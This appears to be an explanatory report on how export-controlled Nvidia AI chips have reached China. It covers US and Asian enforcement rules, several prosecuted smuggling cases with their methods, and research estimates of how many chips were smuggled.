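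Where a licence requirement depends only on the destination, BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing what the exporter knew. A federal appeals court accepted that the export regulations allow this in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Where the requirement depends on the end user or end use, the case often depends on what the exporter knew, and a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. Proving that a server went to Malaysia is much easier than proving that the seller knew it would go on to China.

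The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a firm from taking part in American exports. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the licences that BIS said it needed.

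A seller that makes $1 million on a $10 million order could face a civil penalty of $20 million. If BIS always collected the full amount from sellers it caught, the sale would lose money on average whenever the chance of being caught was above 5 per cent. That is a strong deterrent for Seagate. But a reseller with a rented office and no assets has less to lose, like the crew of the cheap boat, because BIS may never collect the money.

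### Enforcement in transit countries

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to move high-performance American AI chips through the country, even if they are only in transit, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The requirement is part of Malaysian law, so officers can act on a missing permit without having to prove that anyone broke American law. Malaysian officials still decide which permits to grant, so The Decoder goes too far in describing Malaysia as effectively an extension of the American controls.

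On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers opened a consignment in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The servers, labelled as computer components, had come by air from one Asian country and were going to another, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The customs department valued them at 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million, including duties and taxes. The department did not name the chips' manufacturer, the smugglers or the destination.

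The value works out at about $180,000 a server. The eight-chip server in the earlier air-freight example sold for $300,000, so these may have been smaller or older machines, or customs may have used a low price. Customs officers could probably have seized falsely declared cargo before the permit rule existed, so the seizure is weaker evidence that Malaysia's export controls work than The Next Web takes it to be.

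Singapore has said it has no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors have used fraud law instead. In February 2025 they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The government later put the value of the servers at about $390 million and said they had gone on to Malaysia, though it did not know whether they had stayed there. A conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison.

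Prosecutors can bring a fraud charge whether or not Singapore restricts the export of chips, because the alleged crime is lying to the supplier. They can use the false end-user statement as evidence, but they must also show that somebody was trying to deceive the supplier. This is harder if the supplier's own staff know the real destination and help to hide it.

Taiwan has its own licensing system for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. Its prosecutors have indicted nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. A country with such a system can treat an unlicensed shipment to China as an offence in itself, even if the exporter and the supplier colluded.

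### Caps on whole countries

The American government can also restrict what a transit country receives. The January 2025 framework from the Bureau of Industry and Security, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have done this by dividing the world into three groups. The United States' closest allies could have bought advanced chips with few limits, while countries under an American arms embargo would have remained largely barred. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Poland, would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s.

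A cap can limit leakage even if officials believe every false statement, because smugglers cannot divert chips that never arrived. But this cap did not count smaller orders. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence, according to National Law Review. Thirty front companies each buying the full amount would have obtained 51,000 chips in a year, more than the country's cap for the whole period.

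BIS never enforced the rule and abandoned it in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Licences for five countries

The replacement rule came into force on 19 November 2026. Its Federal Register text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but BIS has to process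 the licence applications.

BIS will judge applications case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it will consider American security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A government that wants its companies to get chips therefore has a reason to police the resale of those chips. The 1985 offer of easier licensing to countries outside CoCom relied on the same incentive.

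The requirement does not apply if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. In exchange, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. National Law Review does not mention serial numbers among these details. If the reports omit them, an inspector could count the servers at a site but would need other records to tell whether they were the ones reported.

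The exemption is sensible if American companies have more to lose from breaking American law than resellers abroad do. But it depends on the buyer being described accurately. ALX Solutions, the firm at the centre of one smuggling case described earlier, was based in California.

The United Arab Emirates has separate and easier terms under a July 2026 rule. Exporters generally need a licence to send advanced chips there too, but not if all the parties to the transaction are on a preapproved list, as Holland & Knight explain. When exporters do need a licence, officials start from a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The country's past as a transit hub can hardly explain these easier terms alone, since traders there supplied Iran and, more recently, Russia.

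The strongest reason for licensing by destination is that officials learn about a sale while they can still stop it. Before November, an exporter who knew of no Chinese connection could ship chips to a Malaysian company without applying to BIS. Now the exporter needs a licence, so officials can ask for more information about the company or arrange a visit before the chips ship. If an exporter ships without a licence, BIS only has to prove where the chips went. The rule also covers a Malaysian reseller's sale to another company in Malaysia, which an American customs officer would never see.

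Officials will still have to decide whether to believe the buyer, and they will have many more buyers to assess. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly rank among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. Many of these imports went into data centres that rent out computing power, so the volume of imports is weak evidence of smuggling. If BIS reviews each application carefully, lawful customers may wait a long time, but if it hurries, it may license a well-prepared front company, and the licence would make that company's later shipments look more legitimate.

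Another objection is that the trade will move to a sixth country. Traders supplying Russia found new routes within two to four months of the 2022 sanctions. BIS works more slowly, and its final rule came sixteen months after news reports described a draft for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025. The new rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting another senior official, which should be quicker. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions or tighter licensing under the rule.

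Smugglers who move to another country also have to find new forwarders and officials they can trust, and a front company claiming to need thousands of chips is less plausible in a country with few data centres. Whether these difficulties deter them depends on how much more a server sells for in China. Requiring licences for every country would leave smugglers nowhere to move, but BIS would then have to review sales to Germany and Japan as well, or exempt them and risk diversion there.

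## How have restricted AI chips reached China?

Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Thailand could generally buy advanced AI servers without a licence, unless it had a Chinese parent. Sellers therefore had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was genuine. Since late 2025, American prosecutors have described in five cases how smugglers tried to deceive the sellers. At least two men and one company have pleaded guilty, but much of what prosecutors describe is still only alleged.

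### Who checks the buyer

Nvidia's chips usually pass through a server builder, such as California's Super Micro, and often a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data centre. Each seller knows its own customer but often has to take that customer's word about the next buyer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips had come "from our customers' customers' customer", according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* in The Korea Times.

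A server builder can also ask for the end user's name before the sale and pass it to Nvidia, which can refuse to supply the chips. This seems to have stopped one large order, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 Tommy Shad English, from Atlanta, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. They say he certified that the servers were not going there and paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024.

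He then asked the server company to copy two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, on emails about its compliance review. The company replied that Zheng's firm was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was among the recipients. The chip designer tried but failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale collapsed.

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* says the builder was probably Super Micro and reports that it refunded the deposit, so the failed attempt cost the buyers little. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again under the name of a second Thai company, this time for 500 servers, but that order also failed. CRN reports the order as 500 chips, which would fill only about 63 eight-chip servers.

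Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its checks worked. They did work on these orders, but the buyers had made the scheme easy to spot by including a Chinese firm on the email thread and leaving out the supposed customer. A front company with an office, a website and a Thai employee to answer questions would have been harder to detect.

### Small consignments

Some restricted chips have reached China in travellers' luggage. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese student had carried six Nvidia chips home from Singapore in his suitcase. It also found more than 70 sellers advertising restricted chips online. A courier like this risks losing only a few chips per trip, but a buyer who wanted 1,000 chips would need 167 such trips.

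A smuggler can move more chips by setting up a company in the United States. An American firm needs no export licence to buy chips from an American supplier, so the supplier may treat it as an ordinary domestic customer. The smuggler then has to export the chips under a false description or destination.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used a front company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company, Janford Realtor, never took part in a property deal. The indictment alleges that two shipments totaling 400 A100 chips, enough for 50 servers with eight chips each, got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers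 with H100 chips and one of 50 H200 chips. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China.

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston, worked on a larger scale. His company, Hao Global, had been inactive since 2014 and operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Between October 2024 and May 2025 it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, and paid $53 million. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence. He sent his first batch, described in the paperwork as "Computer Servers", to Singapore in November 2024, and it went on to Hong Kong.

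Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, two months before prosecutors announced the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China, less than a third of the $160 million announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

Another part of Gatekeeper shows how smugglers prepared chips for export. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, alleges that a Hong Kong logistics company and its partners bought Nvidia hardware through straw buyers, who pretended to be buying for themselves or for customers in permitted countries. The goods allegedly went to warehouses in New York and New Jersey, where workers known as "engineers" replaced the Nvidia labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented company. The export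 filings then described the contents as adapters or "contactor controllers".

With the new labels, a customs officer who opened a box would have had to recognise the hardware to tell that the description was false. The delivery orders sent to the warehouse company listed only the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. But the company's representative had attended at least one of the inspections and seen that the goods were all marked "Nvidia".

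The agent accuses Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, of hiring the workers. One worker said he had done four or five such jobs and got the warehouse addresses from a group chat of 20 to 30 people. He told agents that Gong never explained the purpose, but that he had seen videos about the export ban and suspected "it was not a good thing".

The Wire China reports that Gong and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly recruited inspectors for the relabelled goods and told them not to mention China, have pleaded not guilty. It adds that many of the chips in the case were the same model that the government decided, on the day it announced the case, to let China buy.

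### One buyer for thousands of servers

The Super Micro case involves far larger quantities than Janford's 400 chips. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian firm they call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. They accuse three men of directing these purchases for customers in China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and director of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

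Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records showing that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of these servers went to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. The announcement does not say how much of the remaining $2 billion also went to China. *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

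Greg Lui, a Californian dealer, allegedly used a similar route, sending over $300 million of servers to China through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The FBI says he sold them to the Chinese government. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

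This works out at about $280,000 a server. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers with 14,500 chips, 36 times as many as Janford allegedly got into China. The true number may be lower, because Super Micro's newer models cost more.

The payments to Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, also looked unusual. Prosecutors say it received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies do not normally pay for the goods they carry, so a bank that knew the payers' business had reason to ask who the real buyer was.

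Large schemes need a company that can plausibly order thousands of servers, and sometimes help from inside the supplier, but one false end-user statement can then cover hundreds of millions of dollars of goods. The smugglers are also less likely to lose the cargo than the size of the orders might suggest. A navy that catches a blockade runner seizes the ship and everything on board, whereas an auditor who visits a front company three months after delivery may find that the servers are already in China.

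### Dummy servers

Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the auditors saw non-working replicas in a rented warehouse, and that the real servers had already left for China.

Commerce Department officials planned their own inspection in December. On the 18th, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others preparing the dummy servers. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them to the dummy servers and packed the servers in Super Micro's boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly answered questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

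The serial numbers could therefore match the sales records even though the machines did not work. Random sampling is good at detecting missing servers, but it would not have helped an inspector who checked only the stickers. If every machine was a replica, switching on one would have revealed the fraud. But a storage warehouse may not have a suitable power supply for running a server, and the buyer could say that its data centre was not ready.

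Replicas are cheap compared with what they hide. Even at $1,000 each, 2,107 of them would cost about $2.1 million, less than half a per cent of the $510 million. The trick also takes advantage of the separation between Super Micro's auditors and its sales managers. If the charges are true, the auditors were checking a buyer that one of the company's own directors had helped to present as genuine.

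Super Micro says the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it has cut ties with all three men. Prosecutors have not charged the company. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. (EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but news outlets reported the plea a month earlier.) He must give prosecutors information and testimony if asked. Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027.

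### How investigators found out

An anonymous email with screenshots of messages between English and Zheng alerted BIS to the Thai orders in early 2024, according to CRN. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off law enforcement, and both accounts could be true. Two years later, border officers at Newark airport took Kelly's phone. In the "GPU Partnership" group chat, they found Zheng's instruction not to mention China in a message to possible partners. Prosecutors charged all three men in March 2026.

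In the New Jersey case, a representative of the warehouse company told agents on 10 May 2025 about pallets waiting for shipment. An undercover agent watched the relabelling two days later, and agents then seized more than $30 million of equipment. The indictment of Lui relies on emails and bank records.

As in the Toshiba case, much of the evidence came from people involved in the trade or from what they had written down. Investigators would be less likely to find smugglers who trusted fewer people and kept their plans out of group chats, so the cases in court records may make smugglers look more careless than they usually are.

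| Case | Route to China | Amount | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in about three weeks | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large (December 2026) |
| Lui | California, then Malaysia or Singapore | Over $300 million | Indicted and arrested (October 2026) |
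| Zheng, Kelly and English | California, then Thailand | $170 million order, never delivered | Charged (March 2026) |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Texas and other states, some of it through Singapore and Malaysia | At least $160 million exported or attempted by Hsu; about $50 million arrived | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty (October 2025); Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty (by early 2026) |
| Janford Realtor | Florida, then Malaysia or Thailand | 400 chips allegedly delivered; two further shipments stopped | Four people indicted (November 2025) |

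EconoTimes also mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not say in which cases. Some defendants' legal status may therefore have changed since the dates in the table. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers in their own B300 case entered China.

### Megaspeed

A cloud company can use thousands of servers itself, so a large order is weak evidence of diversion. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and was an official Nvidia cloud partner. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

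In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

Huang explained the decision to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that data centres often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months before installing them, and that Nvidia had wanted to inspect them. Nvidia eventually got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to see all the boxes, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped sales.

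To find out whether chips were missing, Nvidia would have had to compare Megaspeed's purchases with the chips at Megaspeed's sites. It could not complete that comparison without access to all the boxes, and an incomplete count would not settle whether chips had been smuggled. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that Huang had earlier claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and accusing him of lying. She also said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it was still investigating.

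The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The department had added no one to the list since October 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay ten days before the listing. Nvidia's refusal to sell had presumably already alerted Megaspeed, leaving investigators little reason to wait for the sake of secrecy. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

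One of the six companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. In 2024 it lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. If it had defaulted, Apex, which has a Chinese parent, might have had a claim on its servers, even if they never left Malaysia. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake.

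The listing may also have a gap. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, says it does not apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his view that Megaspeed could still get foreign-made chips unless another rule covered them. The omission may matter less than he suggests, because the five-country rule that took effect four days earlier covers advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

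At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. His denial does not fully answer the legal question, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware of a high probability that chips would be diverted. Investigators also have to establish what warning signs Nvidia saw and whether it followed them up.

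It is unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said that Jensen Huang had described Teter as responsible for it, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Jensen Huang also acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government. He denied giving her sensitive information about the company. Either way, the board did not know about the relationship, so it could not protect the company's checks on Megaspeed from a conflict of interest. Nvidia has since formed an export-control committee and announced a compliance officer who will report to both Jensen Huang and the board.

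### Chips as contraband

AI chips are worth even more for their weight than the ashes smuggled across Lake Champlain or the liquor of Rum Row, but far fewer firms can supply them. The United States can therefore ask Nvidia and a few server builders to turn away suspicious customers, which the Coast Guard had no way to ask of every distillery. In the Thai case, one refusal stopped 600 restricted servers. Refusals become less effective with each resale, because a reseller with servers in stock can sell them without asking Nvidia for more.

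Smuggled chips also stay in use for years. North Korea has to keep importing oil because it burns what it receives, but a server smuggled in 2024 can still be working in 2028. The propeller-milling machines that Toshiba sold to the Soviet Union were durable in the same way. If smugglers deliver 10,000 chips a year and each works for five years, the number in use eventually levels off at 50,000. If officials then stopped all smuggling, the last of those chips would not wear out for another five years. But the stock would lose value sooner, because newer chips do the same work faster and with less electricity.

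AI chips are harder to hide than liquor because they use so much power. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 2,107 servers that Super Micro's auditors counted would have needed around 21 megawatts, plus more for cooling, if they had been real and running. A buyer that claims to be operating them should be able to show a matching electricity bill. Once the servers are in China, their power use is much less of a risk to the smugglers, because the local authorities have no duty to look for them.

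The final difference is that a large group of AI servers needs maintenance. An Nvidia spokesman told Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products, and that the complexity of data centres makes smuggling "extremely difficult and risky". Nvidia has an interest in playing down the trade, and in July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips. A repair shop can replace a failed fan or memory module, but it is less likely to be able to help a developer whose training run keeps failing across thousands of linked chips. The lack of official support therefore probably hurts the largest buyers most.

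## How many restricted chips have reached China, and how is the number estimated?

Prosecutors can quantify only the smuggling they have uncovered. Researchers have tried to estimate the total by scaling up the known cases, by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells, and by comparing two countries' customs records for the same trade. The first two methods give central estimates of about 450,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with wide margins on both sides. Researchers have so far applied the third method to only one route.

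### Scaling up the known cases

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists twelve cases of alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips in total. Many were newer models such as Nvidia's B200, which does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the total is equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch left out attempts that it knew had failed.

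Nearly 90 per cent of that total comes from two cases. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents. That figure counts all $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought, not only the $510 million that allegedly went to China in about three weeks. The indictment also says that most of the servers the defendants ordered went there. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, which Epoch estimated by subtracting the roughly 86,000 Nvidia chips that Nvidia found at the company's sites from the 136,000 or more it reportedly imported. The other 50,000 chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in boxes or buildings that Nvidia did not see. Counting only the $510 million of Super Micro servers and nothing from Megaspeed would cut the total from 282,000 to about 57,000.

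Epoch models this uncertainty by assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

To get from the allegations to a total, let A be the amount in the known cases, r the share of it that actually reached China, and d the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Then

L = A × r / d.

The earlier formula for seizures included a factor of 1 − p because a seized chip never arrives. This formula omits it because investigators often learn of a shipment long after delivery, so a chip can be both detected and leaked. Epoch expects d to be higher than the share of chips that officers intercept, since catching one smuggler can reveal years of earlier deals.

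If half of the 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China and 10 per cent of smuggling has come to light, the total is about 1.4 million. It is about 560,000 if 25 per cent has come to light, and about 180,000 if 80 per cent has.

Epoch's main text gives d a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, the range that the modellers think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. A footnote puts the upper end at 60 per cent. If half the chips arrive, a d of 60 per cent would give an estimate of 235,000, so the discrepancy matters only for the low end of the estimate.

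No data on chips determine d precisely. Epoch took its median partly from studies of tax evasion, where about 25 per cent comes to light, and corporate fraud, where 33 per cent does. It considers both more similar to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. But tax authorities receive a return from every taxpayer and can audit some at random to learn what they usually miss, whereas nobody audits chip buyers at random.

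Cases that surface later are a weak check on the detection rate, d. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* dates Greg Lui's alleged sales of more than $300 million to 2023 and 2024. The Justice Department announced his arrest only in October 2026, after Epoch's count. At $280,000 a server, the sales would come to about 8,600 H100s and add 3 per cent to the list. If d is 25 per cent and half the alleged chips reached China, the smuggling still hidden equals about fifty more cases of Lui's size, or three of Super Micro's.

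Using one detection rate for every case also assumes hidden smugglers resemble the ones in court. Large schemes involve more people and paperwork, so they may be easier to find. If investigators had found half of the smuggling on the scale of Super Micro and Megaspeed but only a tenth of the rest, the total would be about 390,000 instead of 560,000.

Epoch's simulation of this method varies all these assumptions at once and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

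### Counting dealers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers in July 2024. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

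In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) used reports like these to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024. They broke the trade down into factors, such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sells in a year, and gave each factor a plausible range. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values together. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

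A note on CNAS's website describes the two kinds of smuggling in the model. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips from server builders or chip makers, and send some of them to China. The number of such cloud companies is one of the model's inputs, but there is hardly any public data on it.

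In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if China made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate was eleven times as high. The trade may have grown faster than they expected, but the revision also indicates that they had little evidence on which to base the first figure.

Grunewald and Fist also tried a more direct count, finding 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese websites. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400 chips, close to the 100,000 that they report. But only some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, so the estimate assumes that the other sellers have similar amounts. Some listings may be fake, and two dealers can advertise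 the same server. The listings may also miss large sales, since a company that wants thousands of chips probably negotiates directly with a supplier. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

Epoch AI adapted their approach, assuming that in 2024 there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. With 75 dealers, the total would be about 15,000 chips at the low sales volume and 900,000 at the high one, so the estimate depends mostly on how many chips a typical dealer sells. For 2025, when reporters published fewer counts, Epoch widened the range to between 20 and 200 dealers.

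Epoch also allowed for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under the earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch then scaled up the result to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling, assuming that about 82 per cent of chips pass through dealers.

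This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It can count a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another. Dealers also have reasons to exaggerate their volumes to customers, and perhaps to reporters.

### Blending two uncertain numbers

Both of Epoch's methods estimate the same quantity, because every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. Its model takes one draw from each method and averages them, giving more weight to the known cases. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

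The blended median is closer to the dealer estimate of 700,000 than to the 530,000 from the known cases, even though the known cases have more weight. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Suppose two models each give 200,000, 500,000 or 2 million with equal probability, so each has a median of 500,000. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results with a median of 1.1 million, because a single high draw pulls up the average. Epoch's real distributions are less extreme, but Epoch acknowledges that averaging raised its median.

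Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either method's, because a high error in one partly cancels a low error in the other. This is reasonable only if the errors are largely independent. If the model had picked one of the two estimates at random in each run, the lower end of the interval would have been between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. The median would have stayed between 530,000 and 700,000.

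The two methods share some evidence. Epoch lists the brokers known as Mike, William and Leslie Zhou under both diversion and resale. It is also unclear how much the Super Micro case overlaps with the Financial Times's report that more than $1 billion of chips reached China in about three months of 2025. Epoch converts that sum into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Dealers can charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the $510 million of Super Micro servers could have sold for between $765 million and $1 billion. The indictment and the newspaper report could therefore cover mostly the same machines, though the reporters also found other brands.

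### Three estimates with a common ancestor

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 193,500 to 1.3 million. Epoch dates the article to April 2025, but it discusses the Super Micro charges of March 2026. The table gives the yearly estimates as Epoch restates them, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

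| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled, because smugglers had switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

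The medians are fairly close, but the three groups did not work independently. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch also took its ranges for dealers and their sales from them. All three drew on the same handful of newspaper investigations. If the reporters misjudged what a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

ChinaTalk also counted Grunewald and Fist's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although they had assumed that about a third were older and much slower A100s. Using the converted figure of 103,000 H100-equivalents would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000. Its median estimate for 2025 was also sensitive to single cases, rising from 240,000 before the Super Micro charges to 312,000 after them.

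ChinaTalk reports that a colleague independently estimated China's computing power from what its developers would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. But this match is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because smuggled chips make up only 16 per cent of the total. Twice as many would raise the total to about 3.3 million, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

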